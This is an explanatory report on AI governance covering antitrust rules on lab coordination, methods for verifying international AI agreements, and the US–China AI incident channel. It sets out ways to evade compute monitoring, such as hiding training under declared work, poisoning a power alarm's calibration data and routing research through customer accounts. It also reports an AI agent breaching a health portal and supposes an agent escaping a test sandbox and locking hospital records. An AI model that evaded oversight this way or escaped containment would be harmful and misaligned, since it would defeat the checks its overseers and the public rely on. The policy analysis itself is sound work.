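Regular releases could be more reassuring than a single one. If OpenAI updated the record every month and an evaluator confirmed that no results were missing, a long period without improvement would be some evidence of a pause, though it could also mean that an experiment had failed. Without the evaluator, it could also mean that OpenAI had stopped publishing its best results.

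Evaluators' findings can also alarm people. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its work, which raised fears that the leading companies were close to self-improving AI. The public needed to know this, but a competitor could reasonably conclude from the report that it should automate its own research faster.

### What competition law allows

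Two developers could reassure each other most by exchanging their plans, but that exchange also carries the most risk under competition law. If Anthropic and OpenAI told each other when they meant to train and release their next models, each could safely delay, and customers would then wait longer for better products. If competitors agree to limit what they sell, American courts usually treat the agreement as illegal without considering its benefits. Exchanging information is not automatically illegal, but it can be evidence of such an agreement, especially when the information concerns future plans and the market has few competitors.

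Good motives are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on price competition before the US Supreme Court by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument and held that such a body couldn't decide for itself that competition was dangerous.

European law is strict too, and it covers competition over technology as well as prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler, which had reported the agreement, paid nothing. AI developers would be trying to make their products safer, whereas the carmakers colluded to make theirs worse for the public. But regulators would have to rely partly on the companies' own account to judge whether an agreement was meant to improve safety.

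On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the subscribers treated the leaders' public support for a slowdown as an unlawful agreement. Their case is difficult because American courts require facts that suggest a real agreement, not just similar behaviour. Public praise from three executives for a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement. Private emails about release dates would be much stronger evidence, and the suit gives company lawyers another reason to forbid such emails.

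Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety without this risk. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The two may not disagree. OpenAI can improve its own tests, admit evaluators or pause a training run without anyone's permission, but an agreement with Google that both will wait until March could carry the risk that Amodei's waiver is meant to remove.

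Some competitors dislike the idea of a waiver. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, argued that a small group of companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere has a stake in this, since it would have to follow standards set by larger rivals, but the worry is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss the pace of development could also agree on limits that newcomers find harder to meet. AI Central says that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has described the leading labs' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

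The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the Chamber in November opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance has a useful precedent from 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law, so long as they did not use the exchange to share prices or business plans.

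Similar guidance for AI would make it easier for companies to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models. It probably wouldn't cover sharing the date of the next training run, which is a business plan. A company would still have to decide whether to pause without asking its rivals if they would follow, though an independent evaluator could confirm the pause to them afterwards.

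## How could rivals check an AI agreement without exposing their secrets?

Two governments that agreed to limit AI would want to check on each other, but an inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also learn where the inspected country is weak. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this danger is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

### When an inspection costs too much

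In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, one state can arm in secret while another watches it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret programme costs 0.8 a year and has a 20% chance of producing a weapon worth 10. Cheating then brings an average gain of 1.2. The agreement is worth at most 2 to the cheat, who loses it if the weapon appears or if the other side detects the programme first. If the chance of detection is τ, the expected loss is 2 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), which reaches 1.2 when τ is 50%. (This leaves out the model's discount for later years.)

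An agreement needs inspections if satellites and spies would detect too few secret programmes to deter cheating. For example, cheating might be profitable if only 30% of secret programmes would be detected, but unprofitable if inspections raised that to 60%. But what the inspectors learn could also help their government win a war against the inspected state. If it helps enough, that government would do better to attack than to keep the agreement, so the other state would be foolish to let the inspectors in.

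Iraq faced this problem in the 1990s. To confirm that it had given up its banned weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it still had something to hide. A government that keeps foreigners out of its AI data centres may likewise be honest about its AI but worried about something else.

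Some weapons are easy to count from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, but could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. Those limits would have needed inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had.

### Satellites and missile factories

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without entering the country. The agreements of May 1972 protected this method and did not require either side to admit inspectors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", chiefly satellites, or impede them through deliberate concealment.

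A similar rule for AI could forbid governments to blind satellites that photograph data centres or to disguise their cooling equipment. The rule would reveal little that rivals can't already see, but it would conflict with Mazarr's advice that the United States should conceal part of its AI infrastructure to protect it from attack.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites were not enough to verify the ban, because many of these missiles moved around on trucks. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at short notice. They dropped the demand in August 1987, when the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept it, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American sites.

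The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. For 13 years, American inspectors lived outside a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia. The factory had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. The inspectors did not tour the production line, but they could check departing vehicles big enough to carry an SS-20. An X-ray machine scanned part of the missile inside its canister, which was enough to tell the two types apart. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah in much the same way.

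Many proposals for checking AI are attempts to find a tool like that X-ray machine, one that could answer a single question about a computer and reveal very little else.

### What an AI agreement could limit

The evidence that inspectors need depends on the rule.

| Limit | Evidence of a breach | Innocent or ambiguous explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a training run | Records show more computation than the limit allows, or training that nobody declared | Several permitted runs may look like parts of one large run |
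| Number of chips | A site holds more chips than its owner declared, or registered chips are missing | Chips break, and owners resell them |
| Automated AI research | Logs show AI systems designing and testing new models with little human involvement | Programmers use the same systems for ordinary work |
| Release without tests | A model is in use, but no test record matches it | The developer may have made a small change to a tested model |

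Rivals can easily see a public release, but a model that a developer uses only internally is much harder to check and may be more dangerous.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four questions. Did the declared work happen as declared? Did it follow the rules? Did the known chips do anything else? Does anyone have hidden chips? A rival that wants to cheat needs to evade only one of these checks. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, it would do better to build a hidden data centre.

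The same authors describe six kinds of check: security features inside chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each could eventually answer all four questions, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. They also warn that cheats will probably be able to evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

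### Shavit's original design

Many of these ideas go back to 2023. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check large training runs without seeing the models. (Chinchilla is a language model built by Google DeepMind.) It has three parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a record of the part of the model in its memory. The inspectors receive a hash of this record, a short code computed from the data. They can later check whether a file produces the same code, but they can't work backwards from the code to the file.
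2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. It must show which declared run produced each record.
3. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of chips. If a developer used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips in a forbidden run, checking 300 at random would find at least one of those 1,000 95% of the time.

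Shavit acknowledged that many chips already sold lacked the security features the design needs. The design also can't recall an illegally trained model, because the model's weights can be copied without detection.

### Counting and locating chips

A chip registry would list each advanced chip, its owner and its location. Inspectors would visit a random sample of the chips and might use cameras or identifying marks that are hard to copy. The registry would expose how much computing power a country has and where, which could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues note that the superpowers accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

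Checking a chip's location remotely could replace some visits. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The check fails if someone extracts the key from the chip and uses it elsewhere.

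Location checks are among the more developed methods. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country its chips were in. A chip registry would be slower to set up, because governments would first have to find the chips already in use. Besides knowing who owns each chip, inspectors would have to guard against tricks such as the copied serial numbers smugglers have used.

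### Records made by the chip

Some chips already have security features that could record their work. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could sign a certificate for each job. Confidential computing runs a program on encrypted data in a protected part of the chip. An inspector could use it to test a model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the test questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this kind of testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools.

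These features reveal the least to the inspector if they work, but they would have to withstand tampering by a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. Their record is poor, and Baker and colleagues cite several cases in which researchers with small budgets broke the security of leading companies' chips. Designers often can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

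Some proposals go further and would make chips stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. This would enforce the agreement as well as check it, but whoever issued the licences could switch off a rival's AI industry. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce that danger.

### Sensors on the power supply

Inspectors could avoid trusting the chip by attaching their own sensors to its power cable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a high power reading alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Two studies published in November 2026 show more precisely what power measurements can reveal.

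Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss. The energy needed for an operation depends on things that the operator controls, such as the voltage and the format of the numbers. An operator can therefore do its declared work cheaply, let inspectors assume it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. Leaving aside overheads such as fans, the energy budget allows hidden work of up to

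h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

as a share of the machine's capacity. Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation might need, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation might need.

Hidden work could reach 50% of capacity if the declared work uses half the capacity, each declared operation needs between 1 and 1.5 units of energy, and each hidden operation needs 0.5. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

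Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips put hidden work at 116% in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. A schedule designed to avoid detection by the meter hid at least 41%. When inspectors could re-run the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, they could estimate its energy needs much more accurately. With the tightest restrictions, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

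Power readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned the electrical pattern of the declared work (answering users and sitting idle) and raised an alarm at anything different. It caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among the declared work, typically within three seconds.

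Two earlier studies used programs trained on examples of forbidden work. According to Kimpson, these programs identified ordinary training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but detected as little as 43% and 48% of some kinds of disguised training. A program trained only on permitted work doesn't need examples of each disguise.

The program's weak point is the recording it learns from. In one test, adding 90 seconds of AI training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm's threshold completely hid a later training run. The program still caught ordinary training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chip closely while making the recording.

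The experiment also used only one chip and a very small model, and did not include an operator who kept adapting to evade the alarm. It produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips monitored separately would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips.

### Taps on the network

A hidden training run is of little use if its owner can't get the model out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway would hash everything that passed through it and send inspectors only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. If inspectors asked about a particular hash, the operator would have to submit the matching data for checking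 at a secure facility.

Again, a sample would be enough. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record 96% of the time.

Each side also needs to know the other isn't using the gateway to send secret messages. A passive splitter in the optical fibre would let the operator see everything that reached the inspectors. The gateway would rewrite parts of the outgoing traffic and change its timing, because an operator could hide information in either.

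Cankaya and colleagues have designed the gateway in detail but have not built a working one. They estimate that a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway wouldn't detect hidden work that stayed inside the data centre, or stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the building would also need physical monitoring.

Taps between individual chips could show what work the chips are doing. But the most thorough taps would collect much more sensitive data, and manufacturers would have to redesign equipment next to the chips or in the same package. A simpler option is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. This would slow large training runs more than answering separate users, because training requires chips to exchange far more data.

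### Re-running the work or proving it

Inspectors can check a declaration about a training run by repeating randomly chosen stretches of it. For each stretch, they start from the model as it was when that stretch began and see whether the declared data and code produce the declared result. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run.

An exact match is hard to get because small differences in the order of calculations can change the result slightly. Inspectors would have to accept near matches, which leaves some room for cheating. A developer might also construct a false history that passes the sampled checks. Researchers have proposed tests for such forgeries, but they haven't solved the problem.

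Re-running the developer's computations requires its most valuable secrets: its data, code and model weights. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in a small computing centre that both sides secure. The inspectors would provide and operate the computers, while the developer's government would guard the exits and control what information left. Ideally, the inspectors would leave with only a pass or fail result.

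Cryptographic proofs could make even this unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. In 2023 Shavit judged such methods far too slow for the largest training runs. Proofs that a model produced a particular answer are easier, but they can mislead. Kimpson and colleagues cite research from 2026 showing that a "hollow" model can pass some of them with little computation.

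A proof system can also reveal incidental details. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for checking commercial AI services, lists what outsiders would still learn, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning, an upper limit on the model's size, and when the company updates the model. The proposed system hides the total number of requests. A competitor could learn something about the company's release schedule from the revealed details, though much less than from the company's files.

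### Inspectors, staff and spies

MIRI's report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that many of the ideal methods don't yet work. Its main solution is physical inspections, which it argues can often replace them. This could make an agreement possible sooner, but it also worsens the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors inside a data centre can see more than a hash would reveal.

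Hosts could accompany inspectors, as they do in nuclear inspections, and agree with them in advance which rooms and records to show. Inspectors could examine a building during construction to check for hidden rooms. A cheat could still move equipment before a visit or use another site. Governments could organise such visits fairly quickly, since they have run similar ones in other fields for decades.

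Interviews could reveal violations that equipment misses, because staff might contradict one another or decide to report one. In Baker and colleagues' proposal, employees would see some of what their employer had declared and meet inspectors regularly, which would make it harder for the state to silence them. The questions would have to be narrow, because an interview about a training run could easily turn into one about training methods. Meetings would also give a foreign intelligence agency a chance to recruit staff.

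OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. A violation involving that many people would be hard to keep secret, but a state could give the work to a small, closely watched group. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

National intelligence agencies can check whether a rival is complying without its permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from such agencies. Covert collection is the most mature method, but it increases the suspicion that an agreement is meant to reduce. A government that relies on a secret source may also be unable to show other countries its evidence.

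### Following one training run

Suppose two countries limit each training run to 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A lab in one of them declares a run on 50,000 H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the lab expects to use 40% of that capacity. The run therefore needs about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is within the limit.

| Check | What the rival learns | What should stay secret |
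|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The date, place and size of the run | The training method and the purpose of the model |
| Chip registry and location check | Where the chips are and whether they are all there | What they are computing |
| Power sensors | Whether the pattern matches the declared work | The detailed readings, if they stay in a sealed computer |
| Network gateway | How much data enters and leaves, and when | The data itself |
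| Re-running samples | Whether the transcript is accurate | The weights, code and data, if the secure centre works |
| Tests of the finished model | Whether it passes the agreed tests | Its other abilities |
| Interviews | Whether staff accounts agree, and who worked on the run | Everything outside the agreed questions |

The declaration alone exposes a commercial secret, because a competitor can use it to estimate when the lab's next model will be ready. The lab would probably want the details to go to a joint inspection body that reports only whether the run was within the limit. But if the agreement is meant to give each government early warning of what the other is building, some of this information has to reach the rival.

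The power readings need more protection than they might seem to. Researchers have worked out the structure of AI models from the magnetic signals that chips give off, so a sensor installed to catch cheating could also help a rival steal a model's design. Re-running samples is riskier, because a leak from the secure centre could expose the whole model.

The lab might also try to hide a second run on the same chips. If H100s behaved like the A100s in the tests and the inspectors had only a power meter, the lab could hide work equal to 41% of the chips' capacity, or another 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, as many as in the declared run. The strictest checks would reduce that to about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. An agreement about the most advanced models could probably tolerate a hidden run of that size, at least at first.

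### What the checks could miss

Some people at the leading labs doubt that arms control is much of a guide. "When AI Builds Itself", a June 2026 post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic's Anthropic Institute, favoured having the option to slow or pause frontier development, Scientific American reports. But the post warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The post also noted that the world took decades to build the INF treaty's inspection system and the trust behind it.

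The comparison is accurate for the training run but less so for the data centre, since a building with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide.

Better algorithms also let a developer obey a limit on training compute and still defeat its purpose. If training costs keep falling about fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, then after two years a run just below the limit would produce what had once needed 16 times as much computation. Governments could lower the limit regularly, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres. Models can also gain abilities by spending more time on each answer, with no new training run to declare. Baker and colleagues therefore expect compute limits to work only temporarily, giving time to develop defences.

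Developers can also split a training run across many sites, companies or countries, and each part might fall below the size that requires a declaration. A chip registry or an employee could still reveal that one developer controlled all the parts. But the registry would have to cover small sites and cloud companies in countries outside the agreement, which would make it more intrusive and harder to negotiate.

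Automated research is the hardest activity to check, because it can look exactly like ordinary use. Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase. A model designing its successor uses the same chips as a model fixing a customer's website and does much the same kind of calculation, so Kimpson's alarm would treat both as permitted work.

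A network gateway might help detect forbidden research. If a data centre generated far more text than it sent to customers, its owner would be using the rest internally. But the owner could have many innocent uses for it, and could disguise research by sending it through an ordinary customer account. Somebody would have to read the model's logs to tell the difference, which would expose customers' private data and the lab's research. An AI system in a sealed computer could read the logs instead and report only whether it had found forbidden research. Both governments would have to trust its findings, and nobody has shown that it would work against a developer trying to fool it.

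### How much certainty is enough?

No set of checks will catch everything, so governments have to decide how much cheating they could tolerate. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce the ban, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

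In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses this episode to warn that better technology may not bring an AI agreement closer. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. These restrictions leave more doubt, which opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter inspections, which in turn increase the fear of spying. Opponents can always describe another way to cheat. Some of their objections will be sound, and others will be attempts to kill the agreement.

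Better analysis can increase the risk of exposing secrets, because the same tools that detect cheating can extract secrets from records that seem harmless. A rival could use a series of compliance reports to work out how often a lab runs experiments and how reliable its chips are. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the same general point about small satellites and AI. Before sharing data, a government also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might find in it.

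Daley proposes that each checking method should let the inspected side verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He also proposes that experts from both sides test the methods before negotiating positions harden, and publish how often each one fails, but not how to evade it. He thinks these steps would slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

Inspectors need to detect violations quickly as well as accurately. If they discover a forbidden run after the developer has finished it and copied the model, it is too late for the other side to respond in time. A power sensor that raises an alarm within seconds is therefore useful even if it can't prove a violation, provided that the agreement sets out what happens next. Inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then examine the site more closely, and ask for a temporary halt only if doubts remained.

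Demanding certainty about compliance can be unreasonable, but so can accepting an agreement without checks. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it on an enormous scale.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

An agreement needs less checking if both sides gain more from keeping it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The idea comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons can receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. American alliances also explain some of this restraint, and critics argue that civilian help has sometimes spread weapons technology.

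The leader in an AI race can get a laggard to stop racing by sharing knowledge, even where offering money would fail. If the leader pays all at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, the laggard falls further behind each year until it no longer poses a threat, and the leader can then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise.

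The bargain can work without perfect monitoring. For example, a leader might hide its best discoveries, but that would often mean keeping them out of its products, which would cost it money.

In the model, when the prize for winning is large, the two sides can sometimes avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind has little reason to give up because it has a good chance of winning, while one that is far behind can't threaten the leader enough to get a deal.

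It is unclear whether the gap between the United States and China is large enough for such a bargain. Their public models are about three months apart, which may be too little, but the gap between their unreleased models could be larger. Sharing AI research would also reverse the policy behind the American chip controls. And a laggard has less reason to make concessions for abilities it can already get through distillation.

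The leader would have to choose carefully what to share. Sharing medical AI or cyberdefence might help the laggard without bringing it much closer to superintelligence. But many improvements in AI are general, so knowledge shared for one purpose could help with the research the laggard had promised to avoid.

### Joint research on safety

Rival states could also cooperate on making AI safer, although this carries some of the same risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks. The research could make AI more capable everywhere, as training on human ratings did, or it could help one side more than the other. It could expose sensitive information, for instance when experts test whether a model can help build a biological weapon. A partner could also plant a hidden weakness in software that both sides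 use.

The danger of sharing technical information depends on the subject. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In AI safety, American researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China since 2017 than with those in any other country.

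Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods may be among the most suitable subjects for joint work. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare methods of estimating its size. Similar work on AI verification would show both sides where the sensors fail. They need to know this before they can rely on the sensors, although it would also help a side that wanted to cheat. They could begin without putting any valuable technology at risk. Kimpson, for example, tested his alarm on a model with 168 million parameters, which is far too small to be worth stealing.

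## What can the US–China channel for AI incidents tell each side?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They did not agree to limit AI, so inspectors have nothing to check. But a warning might keep one government from retaliating by convincing it that an AI system from the other country had done damage by accident.

### What the two governments agreed

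Trump and Xi first agreed in May that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials discussed AI again just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, used those meetings to work on the incident channel.

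After the visit, each government published a list of results. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one. Both lists describe a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, with a few differences in wording.

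| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House also says the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list leaves this out. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The Trump administration uses the new term for AI in general, so the difference in wording probably matters little. But an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the model involved was too ordinary to count as superintelligence.

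Neither list obliges anyone to send a warning. The governments agreed to establish a channel, which is less than agreeing to use it.

### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the talks to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier said the talks could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control. China's public summary mentioned none of these topics.

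Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the understanding in two ways. One is that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. The other is that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which would allow it to act alone in minor ones.

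According to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, no written statement from the meeting includes the understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the much more general Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". In 2024 President Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more weapons but is vaguer, since an officer who approves hundreds of computer-chosen targets in an hour would also count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

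It is unclear whether the promised round of the AI dialogue took place. The governments had still not announced a date on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The leaders discussed AI two days later, but Bessent's and Xinhua's accounts of their meeting don't mention a separate session between officials.

### How a warning would have to work

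Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a computer system in China. A useful warning would take four steps:

1. The company notices and tells the US government.
2. American officials decide that the incident is serious enough to pass an agreed threshold.
3. They send agreed details to people in Beijing who are on duty and can understand them.
4. Chinese officials decide whether to believe the message, and what to do about it.

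Paul Triolo, the expert who had criticised claims about Chinese spies in American labs, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Both have partial versions of such rules. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Since November 2025 China has required network operators to report serious security incidents within hours, but that rule mainly covers attacks on the operators' own systems, not harm that a Chinese model causes abroad.

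Slow reporting would make the channel useless. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The governments have not announced what would trigger a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other systems in the other country. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, in which case a warning might arrive after the damage. Triolo's trigger could produce a warning before anyone was hurt, but it would also produce many more warnings, and a rival would learn something from each about what a company's models can do.

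Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government is unlikely to report an attack it ordered, so the attacks reported would mostly be by criminals or terrorists. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affected nuclear command systems.

Nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel. Triolo suggests technical specialists, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions, and CAISI would be the obvious American candidate. EconoTimes notes that the governments also have not said what a side should do when it receives an alert. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

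### The hotline and the accidents agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union had the same difficulty with nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet ambassador in Washington sent urgent messages home by commercial telegraph. In a passage Lawfare quotes, he recalled that his staff could only pray the messenger wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way.

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, a pair of telegraph links between Washington and Moscow. It carried text, which gave translators and leaders time to think. Each government had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither had to send any. Operators tested the line every hour.

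The hotline was useful for explaining actions that the other side could see. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the United States was joining the war.

Leaders could also use the US–Soviet hotline to lie. In December 1979, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan and killed its leader. Leonid Brezhnev then told President Carter over the hotline that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter said publicly that this explanation was false.

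An agreement signed in September 1971 went further and made some warnings compulsory. Each side had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and the weapon's owner had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side also had to report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems if they could create such a risk, and to announce in advance any test of a missile that would fly beyond its territory towards the other. Either side could ask for information about other unexplained nuclear incidents.

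| | 1963 hotline | 1971 agreement | 2026 AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Any emergency | Nuclear incidents that could lead to war, and some missile tests | "AI incidents", not defined |
| Must a government send a warning? | No | Yes | No such duty announced |
| Must it limit the damage? | No | Yes | No such duty announced |
| Who receives the message? | The head of government | The other government, mainly through the hotline if urgent | Not announced |

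When a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire near Bermuda in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev quickly told President Reagan and assured him that the missiles would not launch or explode. But a government that receives a warning may not pass it on to the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile because Norway's advance notice had never reached them.

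Both arrangements survived decades of hostility, probably because they required so little of either government. Neither had to give up weapons, admit inspectors or believe what it read, and both wanted to avoid a war that started by mistake. This kind of communication continued after the Cold War. In November 2024, Russia used a channel created for nuclear warnings to alert the United States shortly before firing a new missile at Ukraine, which the United States was arming.

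AI is harder to fit into such an agreement. Governments own nuclear weapons and know where they are, whereas companies own most AI agents and may not know everything those agents are doing. Anyone with suitable chips can run the models that Chinese developers publish, so Beijing might know nothing about an attack that used one.

### An accident at a hospital

Suppose a Chinese developer is testing an agent that looks for security flaws. The agent escapes from the test system, enters the network of a hospital group in Ohio and locks the patient records. Twelve hospitals start turning ambulances away. American investigators trace the intrusion to China while the two governments are arguing over Taiwan. They can't tell from the damage alone whether anyone ordered the intrusion.

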